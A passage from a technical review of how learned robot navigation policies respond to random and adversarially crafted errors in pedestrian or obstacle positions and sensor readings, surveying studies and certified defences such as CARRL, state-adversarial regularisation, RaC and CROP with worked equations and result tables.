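|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | At least 96% | 78.0% | 73.9% |
| 5 | At least 96% | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| 6–9 | At least 96% | 67.0% | 43.6% |
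| 10 | At least 96% | 59.6% | 39.2% |
| 11–14 | 82.1% | 36.2% | 17.8% |

The policy coped well with up to 10 obstacles, the number in its training scenes, as long as their positions were exact. With false positions, its success rate fell well before the count reached 10. Under the replacement attack, going from 1–4 obstacles to 10 cut the success rate by almost half. A test in a nearly empty scene can therefore make a policy look much more tolerant of position errors than it would be in a crowd.

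In the most crowded group, the policy failed in 17.9 per cent of cases even without an attack, so false positions did not cause every collision there. The attacks still lowered the success rate by 46 and 64 percentage points, more than in any other group.

Wu and colleagues exclude this group from their later comparisons and from the success rates in their introduction, which are 68.3 per cent under the disturbance attack and 52.2 per cent under the replacement attack. In one passage they give 66.9 and 57.3 per cent instead, but these are probably a mistake, because the group results above average to the figures in the introduction.

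### Why larger errors did less harm

Wu and colleagues found that larger position errors caused fewer collisions when they repeated the attacks with two wider error distributions, in cases with 1 to 10 obstacles. One was a normal distribution that they write as N(0,2), which is wider than the original whether the 2 is the variance or the standard deviation. The other was uniform from −4 to 4 for each coordinate.

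| Distribution of the random values | Success, disturbance attack | Success, replacement attack |
|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) | 68.3% | 52.2% |
| N(0,2) | 78.2% | 60.3% |
| Uniform from −4 to 4 | 83.8% | 78.1% |

In all three versions of the replacement test, the false positions contain no information about the true ones. The versions differ only in where the false obstacles appear, yet success ranges from 52.2 to 78.1 per cent. Lost information alone can't explain that difference, so the rest must come from how the robot reacts to obstacles that are not there.

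A false obstacle near the robot's route can make it swerve into a real one, while a false obstacle several metres away may have no effect. The narrowest distribution puts most false obstacles near the middle of the scene, where routes tend to cross. Wu and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, but running the policy with no obstacle positions could test it. The collision rate in that test would measure the harm from missing information, and any further collisions under an attack would come from the misleading information.

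Such a test would also show how hard the scenes are. With 1 to 4 obstacles and replaced positions drawn from the widest distribution, the robot still reached its goal in 91.7 per cent of cases, so a robot with almost no accurate information about the obstacles can evidently cross most of these scenes without a collision.

These results cannot be scaled down to errors of 10 or 20 cm, because the harm does not rise steadily with the size of the error. If a person's recorded position were off by 20 cm, the robot would still react to roughly the right place and would collide mainly when it had planned to pass close to the person. Errors of a metre also cause collisions in other ways.

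### Are learned policies more robust than ORCA?

Wu and colleagues ran the same two attacks on SARL, the attention-based policy, and on ORCA, the geometric method. SARL succeeded in 66 per cent of cases under the disturbance attack and 44.6 per cent under the replacement attack, while ORCA succeeded in 17.2 and 15 per cent respectively. Wu and colleagues conclude that learning-based methods withstand attacks on obstacle positions better than conventional ones.

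The planners' success rates with exact positions are not reported, so the gap could in principle reflect a weak ORCA baseline. That is unlikely, because when a separate network corrected the attacked positions, ORCA succeeded in about 91 per cent of cases and SARL in about 95 per cent. Compared with those figures, the attacks lowered ORCA's success rate by about 75 percentage points and SARL's by between 29 and 51, so ORCA was clearly more fragile in this test.

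ORCA's result is also too low for missing information to be the main cause, because the LSTM policy still reached its goal in 78.1 per cent of cases when widely scattered random positions replaced the true ones. ORCA's reactions to false obstacles probably caused many of its collisions. Under its half-plane rule, a single false obstacle can exclude the safe velocities and leave only ones that lead to a real obstacle. A learned policy has no such rule and can give a false obstacle less weight.

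The general conclusion is broader than the test supports, though. ORCA is only one conventional method, and its behaviour depends on how its parameters are set. The two learned policies are closely related and take similar lists of obstacle states as input, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of learned policy. The errors were also far larger than those of a working tracker. With errors of 10 or 20 cm, the collision rate may depend mainly on how much room a planner leaves around people, which an engineer can increase in ORCA by enlarging the radii.

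SARL was more robust than ORCA, but it still failed in about a third of cases under one attack and more than half under the other.

### Errors of a few centimetres

Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, tested much smaller errors in a simulation where a robot and three people pass through a corridor 1.75 m wide. They generated 200 scenarios with different starting points and destinations for the people, then repeated them while increasing the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.2.

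None of the three planners they compared is a learned policy. All three use model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short stretch of the robot's future path and carries out only the beginning of it. They differ in how they predict people's movements:

- SICNav assumes that people avoid collisions according to ORCA, and it plans the robot's path and people's reactions together.
- SICNav-Diffusion adds a neural network, trained on data, that predicts where people intend to go.
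- The third planner assumes that everyone keeps walking at the same velocity and does not react to the robot.

Samavi and colleagues counted the robot's collisions with people, its collisions with walls and the times it froze, and measured how long it took to reach its goal. They report that the differences between planners in travel time and in collisions with people began to shrink once the standard deviation of the noise passed 0.03. They plot the results without listing a collision rate for each planner, so the finding is about how the planners compare, not how many collisions a given amount of noise adds.

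If the position noise is in metres, 0.03 is 3 cm, well below the average errors of 0.13 to 0.18 m that Plozza and colleagues measured for a lidar tracker. SICNav had outperformed the constant-velocity planner in earlier laboratory experiments, where a motion-capture system supplied the positions. The simulation suggests that such an advantage may not hold when a robot relies on its own sensors. The same doubt applies to learned policies, since researchers usually rank them using exact positions.

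The corridor's width may help explain why such a small amount of noise mattered. The robot that Samavi and colleagues drive outdoors is 0.46 m wide. If a robot of that width passes a person 0.6 m wide in this corridor, 0.69 m of free space remains. Split equally, that is 0.23 m between the robot and the person, and 0.23 m between each of them and the nearest wall.

However, this result doesn't isolate the effect of wrong pedestrian positions, because Samavi and colleagues added noise to everything at once, including the robot's own position and velocity, people's velocities and the positions of the walls. An error in the robot's own position shifts the walls and all the people in the same direction relative to the robot. They call the analysis preliminary and plan to vary each source of noise separately and to add delays.

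In *Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance*, Hart and Okhrin (2022) trained a policy on short scenes with a high risk of collision, then added normally distributed noise to its sensor signals. Its performance fell only marginally, which they take as a sign of solid robustness.

Their scenes were easier than a crowd because they had at most three obstacles, each moving in a straight line at constant speed. The policy also received the predicted time and distance of closest approach for every obstacle, so it did not have to work these out from positions and velocities. In the main part of the study, the robot and each obstacle had a collision radius of 3 m, ten times the radius that Wu and colleagues used. An error of 20 cm is small compared with obstacles of that size but large compared with a person. The result shows that noise doesn't always cause many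 collisions, but it doesn't establish how much noise is safe for a robot among pedestrians.

### When the lidar or camera fails

Policies that use raw sensor data can fail in a different way. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) tested such policies in a simulated 10 m by 10 m maze with stationary obstacles and no pedestrians. The policy received 20 lidar distances and the direction and distance of the goal. At the start of each episode, the simulator placed a rectangular zone at random in the maze. Inside this zone, noise of up to 5 m corrupted every lidar distance.

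Wisniewski and colleagues trained policies with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, TD3 and PPO, and tested each in five rounds of 100 episodes. Without noise, the TD3 policy reached its goal in 87.2 per cent of episodes and the PPO policy in 83.0 per cent. With a noisy zone of 7 m by 7 m, about half the area of the maze, the rates fell to 51.4 per cent for TD3 and 35.2 per cent for PPO.

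Crashes did not necessarily rise by the same amount as these figures. Wisniewski and colleagues plotted 100 runs of the PPO policy with and without the noise, and did the same for a second PPO policy trained in mazes with a smaller noisy zone.

| Policy and test | Reached goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without noise, tested without noise | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| Trained without noise, tested in the 7 m zone | 26 | 24 | 50 |
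| Trained with noise, tested without noise | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Trained with noise, tested in the 7 m zone | 49 | 51 | 0 |

In the noisy maze, nearly all the additional failures of the policy trained without noise were timeouts. The robot tended to stop inside the noisy zone. The policy trained with noise kept driving and reached the goal almost twice as often as the other policy, but it also crashed more than twice as often.

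The reward explains this. The policy lost 1 point for a crash and 1/50 of a point for every step. An episode lasted at most 50 steps, so running out of time also lost it 1 point. A policy trained in noisy mazes therefore had nothing to gain by waiting, but it had some chance of earning the reward for reaching the goal if it drove on. Among pedestrians, a collision is far worse than a late arrival, so a policy trained with such a reward would learn the wrong behaviour.

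Complete camera failure also made a robot stop. Wisniewski and colleagues tested a camera-based PPO policy in a maze with the obstacles removed and the goal in the centre. With a working camera, the robot reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the camera went black within a 3 m square around the goal, it succeeded in only 5 because it stopped after entering the square.

Wu and colleagues' robot, in contrast, never ran out of time under attack. Wisniewski and colleagues think their robot stopped because the noisy readings were unlike anything in its training. A false obstacle position usually looks like an ordinary one, so it gives a state-based policy no similar sign that something is wrong. This may be why the position attacks led to collisions while the lidar noise led mostly to timeouts, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

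### Random and crafted errors of equal size

Everett and colleagues tested their defence in collision experiments where they applied crafted errors to another agent's position. Other studies of crafted errors change different parts of the observation, but some directly compare crafted errors with random ones.

One of them, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), used a small physical robot that drove on wheels around an indoor track. This is a different group from the one that built the laser-only policy. A learned policy steered the robot using 130 numbers, of which 128 summarised the camera image and two gave its speed and turning rate. The attack could change each number by at most 0.1. A test segment lasted 300 steps unless the robot left the track first.

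Crafted errors made the robot leave the track in 17 of 19 segments, even though the attacker had no access to the policy's internal values. The robot stayed on the track in all 5 segments with random errors within the same bound and in all 20 segments without an attack. The errors were in the summary of the image, not in anyone's position, and no pedestrians were involved.

If crafted and random errors were equally harmful, a split as uneven as 17 of 19 for crafted errors and 0 of 5 for random errors would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times. But five segments are too few to show that random errors are harmless, because the result is compatible with a true exit rate of up to 45 per cent.

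The random errors were also smaller on average than the crafted ones. Fan and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment by giving both kinds of error the same overall magnitude. They also raised the bound to 0.2 and gave the attacker access to the policy. The crafted errors caused an exit in all 9 segments and the random errors in none of 9. Since the magnitudes matched, the difference in this experiment was clearly due to the direction of the errors.

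In their simulations of five driving and flying tasks, each with three error bounds, crafted errors caused more safety violations than every kind of random error in 12 of 15 conditions. In one task, a simulated drone had to stay in a corridor and below a speed limit. With a bound of 0.1, the average violation score over a 300-step episode was 128.8 for random errors, 65.6 for errors crafted without access to the policy, and 267.1 for errors crafted with access. Poorly crafted errors can therefore do less harm than random ones, and a test that relies on them can underestimate the danger of both crafted and random errors.

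The effect of position errors also depends on how well an attack searches for harmful ones. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attacks on learned policies in three simulated navigation tasks, all with the same bound of 0.1. The gradient sign method, which takes a single step, reduced the average reward by 11, 3 and 18 per cent in the three tasks. The most effective attack, which took 50 or 100 steps, reduced it by 23, 21 and 41 per cent.

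Duan and colleagues report rewards but no collision rates, and a policy can earn more reward while becoming less safe. In Fan and colleagues' drone task, raising the bound on the crafted errors increased the average reward from 829 to 964, but the drone also broke the safety rules far more often, and its violation score rose from 8.7 to 256. A fall in reward therefore shows that an attack affected the policy, but not how many collisions it caused.

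### The results side by side

| Study | Type of error | Size of error | Planner | Sample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Random, in obstacle positions | Standard normal | Learned, LSTM-based | 15,000 cases per condition | Collisions rose from 4.5% to 38.1% (disturbance) or 54.7% (replacement) |
| Wu and colleagues | The same | The same | SARL (learned) and ORCA (geometric) | 10 test sets, 1–10 obstacles | Success 66% and 44.6% for SARL, 17.2% and 15% for ORCA |
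| Samavi and colleagues | Random, in the states of robot and people and in wall positions | Standard deviation 0 to 0.2 | Three predictive controllers, one with learned predictions | 200 scenarios per noise level | Differences between planners shrank above 0.03 |
| Hart and Okhrin | Random, in sensor signals | Normally distributed | Learned | Scenes with up to three obstacles | Marginal loss of performance |
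| Wisniewski and colleagues | Random, in lidar distances | Up to 5 m, inside a 7 m zone | Learned, TD3 and PPO | 500 episodes per condition | Success fell from 87.2% to 51.4% (TD3) and from 83.0% to 35.2% (PPO) |
| Duan and colleagues | Crafted, in sensor readings | 0.1 per number | Learned | 1,000 episodes, three experiments | Reward fell by 21 to 41% under the strongest attack |
| Fan and colleagues | Crafted and random, in a summary of the camera image plus speed and turning rate | 0.1 per number | Learned, on a physical robot | 19 crafted and 5 random segments | 17 track exits with crafted errors, none with random errors |

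The rows cannot be ranked against each other, partly because the error sizes have no common unit. An error of 0.1 in an obstacle's coordinate is 10 cm, but the same error in one of the 128 numbers that summarise an image has no equivalent in centimetres. Changing all 128 at once may also alter what the robot perceives more than moving one person would.

Of the two policies, the one with the higher success rate was more dangerous to pedestrians. The policy that Wu and colleagues tested under the replacement attack succeeded in 45.3 per cent of runs, but its robot hit something in more than half. The PPO policy succeeded in only 35.2 per cent of runs in the noisy maze, where the robot mostly ran out of time.

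Two collision rates are comparable only if the scenes were similar. Under the same attack, Wu and colleagues' policy succeeded in 78.0 per cent of cases with 1 to 4 obstacles but 36.2 per cent with 11 to 14.

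## Can the robot choose an action that is safe wherever the pedestrian may be?

If position errors never exceed a known bound ε, a robot can consider every place where the pedestrian might be and choose the action with the least bad worst outcome. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced CARRL, an add-on that applies this idea to trained policies. Everett and colleagues extended it in the 2020 paper that defines the ε-ball. CARRL changes only how the robot picks an action from the Q-values and leaves the network's weights as they are.

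A safe action may not exist. If a pedestrian is close and ε is large, every available command may lead to a collision for at least one of the pedestrian's possible positions. CARRL then picks the command with the least bad worst case.

### Choosing by the worst case

An ordinary policy based on Q-values takes the action with the highest one at the observed position. The rule that CARRL approximates is

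a* = argmaxₐ min Q(**s**, a), with the minimum over all **s** in B(**ŝ**, **ε**),

where **ŝ** is the observation that the robot received. The centre of the ball is now **ŝ**, not the true observation. If the error is within the bound, the true observation lies somewhere inside.

Suppose turning left has a Q-value of 0.1 at one position in the ball, while turning right has a Q-value above 0.1 at every position in it. The rule then cannot choose left, but an ordinary policy can if it receives a false position at which left looks best.

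Finding the exact minimum for a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast, and the robot has to choose a command several times a second. CARRL therefore calculates a lower bound Qₗ on each action's minimum and takes the action with the highest Qₗ.

### A bound for one neuron

The difficulty comes from the ReLU, the function that each neuron in the network's inner layers applies to its input z. It returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose z must lie between l and u. If l and u are both positive, the output is z, and if both are negative, it is 0. If l is negative and u is positive, either case is possible, and the ReLU's graph has a kink inside the interval.

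CARRL encloses an undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. The upper line joins the ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph never bends downwards, so it stays on or below this line. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. Its slope is between 0 and 1, so it is below z when z is positive and below 0 when z is negative. Together they give

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

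For example, let x be a pedestrian's sideways distance from the robot's path in metres, and suppose the network has learned

Q(straight) = 0.2 + 2·ReLU(x − 0.4) and Q(swerve) = 0.3.

The robot observes the pedestrian at distance x = 0.5, and the error is at most ε = 0.3, so the true distance is between 0.2 and 0.8. At the observed distance, going straight has a value of 0.4 and swerving has a value of 0.3, so a robot using the ordinary rule goes straight. But if the true distance is 0.4 or less, going straight has a value of only 0.2. Under the exact worst-case rule, the robot swerves, because the lowest value of swerving over the possible distances is 0.3 and the lowest value of going straight is 0.2.

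CARRL reaches the same decision with its lines. The input to the ReLU, x − 0.4, lies between −0.2 and 0.4, which makes the slope 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The lower line gives

Q(straight) ≥ 0.2 + 4/3 · (x − 0.4),

and the right-hand side is lowest at x = 0.2, where it is about −0.07. Swerving is still worth 0.3, so the robot swerves.

The linear bound is about 0.27 below the exact worst case because the lower line goes below zero, which a ReLU's output never does. The gap doesn't change the robot's action in this example, but if swerving had been worth only 0.1, the robot would have gone straight under the exact rule and still swerved under CARRL.

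### From one neuron to the whole network

For a full network, CARRL starts with the interval of possible values for each input and works out the resulting interval for every neuron, layer by layer. It then replaces each undecided ReLU with one of its two lines. It uses the lower line where the neuron's output raises the Q-value and the upper line where it reduces it. Every step is now linear, so for each action the whole network reduces to a single linear function that never exceeds the Q-value inside the ball:

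Q(**s**, a) ≥ **A**·**s** + Γ.

Here **A** contains one slope for each number in the observation, and Γ collects the constants. A linear function is lowest at a corner of the square of allowed positions. To get there, each coordinate moves by its full εᵢ in the direction that lowers the function, which costs εᵢ|Aᵢ|. The bound is therefore

Qₗ(**ŝ**, a) = **A**·**ŝ** + Γ − Σ εᵢ|Aᵢ|.

In the example, A is 4/3 and Γ is −1/3, so the bound is 0.67 − 0.33 − 0.40, or −0.07 as before. For other ball shapes, the sum becomes a different norm of the same products, such as the square root of the sum of their squares for a disc.

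The calculation is fast because it requires no search. On a desktop processor, Everett and colleagues measured an average of 1.85 ms to compute bounds for all 11 actions in parallel, compared with 0.30 ms for an ordinary pass through the same network. The 2019 version computed bounds for one action at a time and took about 20 ms per decision.

A linear program can give tighter bounds but takes more computation. It applies all the constraints on an undecided ReLU at once, so the output must be at least 0, at least z and at most the upper line. In the example, this gives the exact answer, 0.2. Everett and colleagues compared this method with CARRL in 60 episodes. For ε below 0.1, the two methods chose the same action in more than 99 per cent of steps, so the extra computation had little effect. Their choices differed more at larger ε. In one scene with a large ball, the lowest Q-value that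 Everett and colleagues found by sampling positions was 0.30 for the sharpest right turn, while CARRL's bound was 0.16. They suggest CROWN, a later method in which the lower line can have its own slope. In the example, a flat lower line would also give 0.2.

### The certificate

The same procedure with the lines exchanged gives an upper bound, Qᵤ. From the two bounds, CARRL calculates a certificate, a limit on how much worse its action can be than the best action at the true observation **s**₀:

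maxₐ Q(**s**₀, a) − Q(**s**₀, a_CARRL) ≤ maxₐ Qᵤ(**ŝ**, a) − Qₗ(**ŝ**, a_CARRL).

This holds because the best action is worth at most the highest upper bound, and CARRL's action is worth at least its own lower bound. In the example, the upper bound for going straight is 1.0, at x = 0.8, and the lower bound for swerving is 0.3, so the certificate is 0.7. Swerving does lose the full 0.7 if the pedestrian is actually 0.8 m from the path, because the robot could have driven on.

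Going straight, by comparison, would never have lost more than 0.1. CARRL maximises the worst-case Q-value rather than minimising the loss from not knowing where the pedestrian is. If all distances from 0.2 to 0.8 m were equally likely, going straight would be worth 0.47 on average and swerving 0.3. The rule therefore suits deliberately crafted errors best. With random error, it can give up a lot of reward to protect against unlikely positions.

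### One pedestrian, eleven headings

Everett and colleagues tested CARRL in a simulation with two agents. The learned policy controlled one of them, a robot that moved at a constant 1 m/s and could not slow down or stop. It chose among 11 heading changes of up to 30 degrees to either side. The policy's network had two layers of 64 neurons and trained for 400,000 steps on exact positions. In training, the other agent stood still, walked straight to its goal, or followed ORCA or GA3C-CADRL. In the tests with position errors, it always walked straight to its goal. The errors affected only that agent's two position coordinates, each by up to 0.23 m for crafted errors and 0.5 m for uniform random errors.

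Without the defence, collisions rose steeply as the errors grew. With CARRL, collisions fell as ε increased for both kinds of error, and they fell most where the errors were largest. Everett and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no collision rates in the text, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with other studies.

A larger ε also made the robot more cautious. The average reward rose until ε reached about 0.1 and dropped sharply above about 0.2. At ε = 2, the robot turned away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even though the observed positions in that run were exact.

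The robot flees for several reasons. The linear bounds become looser as the ball of possible positions grows. A large ball also includes positions unlike anything in the training data, so the Q-values there are unreliable. Lütjens and colleagues add that even a robot with perfect Q-values could run away or stop if every action might lead to a collision. This is the freezing robot problem, and a robot that cannot stop has to drive somewhere else.

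The average reward reflects this failure, which the collision rate would not show, but it is a poor guide to choosing ε. A run earns 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 for neither. Ignoring discounting, a policy that reaches its goal in 80 per cent of runs and collides in the other 20 per cent scores 0.75, while one that reaches its goal in 70 per cent and never collides scores only 0.70.

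The bound ε is useful up to about 0.2 m, which is close to the average error of a lidar tracker and well below the error of a single camera, which is 0.5 m or more. A bound has to cover nearly all errors, not just the average one, so 0.2 m may be too small even for a lidar.

The ε with the highest reward rose with the size of the attack when errors were crafted. The link was weaker for random errors, probably because most of them fall well inside the ball, while the gradient sign attack always places the error on its edge. In one of Lütjens and colleagues' examples, with random errors of up to 0.4 m per coordinate, the ordinary policy collided and CARRL with ε = 0.1 did not. If the two coordinates' errors were independent, both would be within 0.1 m only about 6 per cent of the time. The certificate therefore did not apply at most steps, and the robot probably avoided the collision because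 CARRL made it keep a greater distance in general.

The attack was also fairly mild. It used a single gradient step to choose false positions that would mislead a robot following the ordinary rule. An attacker who knew about CARRL could instead target its lower bounds, for example by making a person seem so close that the robot leaves its route.

### Enlarging the pedestrian's radius instead

A simpler defence keeps the ordinary rule but gives the policy a larger radius for the pedestrian. To cover every position in a square of half-width ε, the radius must grow by √2·ε, which is 0.28 m for ε = 0.2 m. Everett and colleagues compared the two defences in two example scenes. For each action shown, the network's Q-values with the larger radius were lower than CARRL's lower bounds, so enlarging the radius was more cautious.

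They attribute CARRL's advantage to its Q-values, which reflect how the other agent is likely to move, including whether it tends to give way. A larger disc takes up the same space however the person behaves. This is a reasonable argument for CARRL, but they compare Q-values, not collision rates. Lowering the Q-value of every action need not change which action is best, so the larger disc could still do better in a test of how the robot drives with each defence.

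### Pedestrians who try to collide

CARRL also helped when the positions were exact but the other agent behaved badly. Everett and colleagues set this agent's behavior with a number λ. At λ = 0.5 it followed ORCA and did half of the avoiding, and at 0 it walked straight to its goal. When λ was negative, it chose once a second, with probability |λ|, to head for where the robot was about to be, so at λ = −1 it always tried to collide.

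The robot had never encountered such an agent in training, and collisions became more frequent as λ approached −1. Increasing ε reduced them because the robot kept farther away, so the agent had less chance of getting close enough to hit it. For every hostile agent tested, some positive ε gave a higher reward than no defence, although the gain was smaller than with position errors. The certificate offers no protection here because it covers uncertainty about where a person is now, not about where a hostile person will move next.

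### Limits of the guarantee

The certificate limits a difference between two of the network's Q-values. It does not limit the chance of a collision, because a Q-value combines safety and speed in one number. With the usual reward and a discount of 0.9 per second, an action that is certain to reach the goal in ten seconds has a value of 0.35. An action with a 70 per cent chance of reaching the goal in five seconds and a 30 per cent chance of a collision after two has about the same value, so CARRL would not favour the safe action.

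A large certificate may not rule out an action that is certain to cause a collision. An immediate collision is worth −0.25, only 0.6 less than the safe ten-second journey, so a certificate of 0.7 does not by itself rule out choosing it. The lower bound Qₗ is more useful because a value of 0.3 means that, according to the network, the action does not lead to a certain collision for any pedestrian position in the ball.

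The certificate assumes that training has produced the correct Q-values, and Everett and colleagues acknowledge that real training does not. If every Q-value were within α of the correct one, the certificate would grow by 2α. With α = 0.1, a certificate of 0.7 would become 0.9. CARRL would still choose the same actions. Nobody knows how to measure α for a trained network.

The guarantee also requires a known error limit ε for every number that may be wrong. In the pedestrian test, only the other agent's position had one, so the guarantee did not cover a velocity error or an undetected person. A limit on velocity error is easy to add, because the closed form accepts a separate εᵢ for each number, but each additional uncertain number subtracts another term from the bound. Everett and colleagues tested only one pedestrian. With several, the rule has to allow for all of them being in the worst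 place at once, which may make the robot too cautious to reach its goal.

CARRL has a further problem that a better network or a better ε would not solve. Its Q-values come from training on exact positions, so they give the value of an action when the robot has exact positions for the rest of the journey. A robot with a faulty tracker, or one under attack, will have wrong positions at the next step too. Its future is then worse than the Q-values indicate, and a lower bound on them can still be too high.

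### Errors at every step

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, a different group from the developers of *NavG*, put the later errors into the theory. Their model is the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At every step, an attacker replaces the true state s with any ŝ from an allowed set B(s). The policy acts on ŝ, but what happens next depends on s. For a fixed policy π, the value of a state under the strongest attacker satisfies

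Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)],

where π(a | ŝ) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and p(s′ | s, a) the probability that s′ follows. Ṽ is on both sides, so the attacker's choice now takes account of all its later choices. It might accept a harmless error at this step in order to trap the robot at the next. Applying the equation repeatedly to any first guess leads to the correct Ṽ, although this is practical only when there are few states.

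Finding the best policy against such an attacker is harder. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example where no policy is best in every state, because any improvement in one state reduces performance in another. In the same example, the policy that is best without an attacker receives no reward under attack, while a random policy receives some.

They also derive a limit on the loss from an attack, the difference between V and Ṽ, which *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) calls the robustness gap. The loss is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any allowed error can cause. The original constant was wrong. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the corrected value,

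2·max|R| / (1 − γ)².

With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9 per step, the limit on the loss in value is 200 times the change in action probabilities. In the pedestrian task, no attack can lower the value by more than 1.25, the difference between the rewards for reaching the goal and for a collision. The limit is therefore informative only if errors change the action probabilities by less than about 0.6 of a percentage point. This is far too loose to certify a robot, but it suggests training the policy so that errors change its action probabilities as little as possible.

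### Training the policy to keep its action

Zhang and colleagues train the policy as usual but add a penalty for the largest change in its output within the ball. For a network that chooses from a list of actions, the penalty applies when an error could make another action score higher than the best one, or nearly as high. For continuous actions, such as a speed and a turning rate, the penalty grows with the change in the command. CARRL cannot handle continuous actions because it compares a finite number of them. Everett and colleagues show how to adapt it to policies that output action probabilities, but those policies must still choose from a list.

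The penalty made a large difference in simulated walking and running. With an ordinary policy, a one-legged robot called Hopper earned a reward of 3,168 without an attack, 733 under the strongest of five attacks, and 2,915 under random errors with the same bound. With the penalty, it earned 3,704 without an attack and 1,224 under the strongest one. Simply training on attacked observations worked badly. When half the training steps were under attack, Hopper earned only 174 even when tested without an attack.

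A policy can choose the same action wherever the pedestrian may be and still be unsafe. In the earlier example, a policy that always went straight would incur no penalty, and only the reward from ordinary training would discourage it. Lütjens and colleagues raise this objection to a similar method, which trains a policy not to change its action but does not ensure that the action is the best one in the worst case.

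Surviving an attack does not prove that a policy is robust. In the video game Pong, one network trained with the penalty kept its perfect score of 21 under attack, but the bounding method could not certify that any of its actions would stay the same for every allowed error.

### Attackers that plan ahead

Everett and colleagues left it to future work to study attackers that plan over several steps. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains such an attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker observes the true state, chooses an error within the bound and gains whatever reward the robot loses. Over many episodes, it learns which errors reduce the robot's reward at later steps.

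Andam and colleagues used attackers of this kind to test trained defences much more harshly than earlier studies, which had used between 30 and 216 attackers. They ran 2,328 attackers, each with different settings, against each combination of defence and simulated robot. Of these, 1,896 had learned their attack by reinforcement learning, and the other 432 chose each error using a learned estimate of the robot's future reward. Testing one combination took about 1,382 processor-hours.

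The table gives the average reward without an attack and then the reward under the strongest attack. SA is Zhang and colleagues' penalty. Radial trains the policy on the worst action probabilities that an error could cause. WocaR-RL favours actions with a high worst-case value, so it is the closest of the three to CARRL.

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
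| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

On Walker2d, all three of the older defences lost more than 80 per cent of their reward. Zhang and colleagues had reported a reward of at least 2,076 under attack for their penalty on the same robot with the same error bound. Part of the difference may come from training, because Andam and colleagues trained their own copies of the defences. Still, a defence that looks strong against five attacks can fail against a better one.

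WocaR-RL, which is based on worst-case values, got more reward than SA or Radial on HalfCheetah and Walker2d without an attack, but almost none under attack. When combined with the SA penalty, it kept more than 90 per cent of its reward on both robots. Andam and colleagues explain this with a new limit on the loss from an attack, which depends on both the worst-case value and how much the policy's actions change with small errors. Other methods based on worst-case values may still fail if small errors change the policy's actions a lot.

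Andam and colleagues developed the two RaC methods. Earlier methods fix the weight of the penalty before training, whereas RaC raises it during training whenever the estimated loss of reward under attack exceeds a set tolerance, such as 20 per cent. The actual loss can exceed the tolerance because the method estimates the loss from samples and leaves out some terms of the theoretical limit. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, RaC-Radial lost 43 per cent of its reward on Hopper.

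None of these robots moved among people, and the table lists rewards rather than collision rates. But the table does show how much a robustness test's result can depend on the attacker. CARRL's lower bound holds at each step whatever the attacker does, but its reduction in collisions was measured against one fairly weak attack.

### Certificates for a whole journey

Other researchers certify a policy by adding noise on purpose. *CROP* (2021) averages the Q-values over many randomly shifted copies of the observation. Averaging smooths out abrupt changes, so a small error in the observation can change the averaged values only slightly. If the best action is far enough ahead of the second best, no error within a certain radius can change the order. With noise of standard deviation σ, this radius is

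r = σ/2 · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest averaged Q-values, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose the Q-values can range from −0.25 to 1, the best two are 0.4 and 0.3, and σ is 0.2 m. The radius is then only 2 cm, much less than a typical lidar error. More noise increases the radius for a given lead, but it also blurs the Q-values and tends to shrink the lead.

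*CROP* also gives a lower bound on the reward of a whole episode with errors at every step. This is closer to what a robot operator needs than a certificate for one action, though it is still a bound on reward.

An average reward can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify a risk-averse measure of the episode's total reward X,

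(1/β) · log E[exp(βX)], with β < 0.

For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a policy with occasional very bad episodes scores lower than a steady one with the same average. The bound comes from running the noisy policy many times without an attack, then working out how far any error within the limit could shift the distribution of outcomes. It holds with 99 per cent confidence.

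In their tests, which included landing a simulated spacecraft and balancing a pole, training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bound, especially for large errors. Too much lowered it again because the policies became over-cautious, much as CARRL's robot did at large ε.

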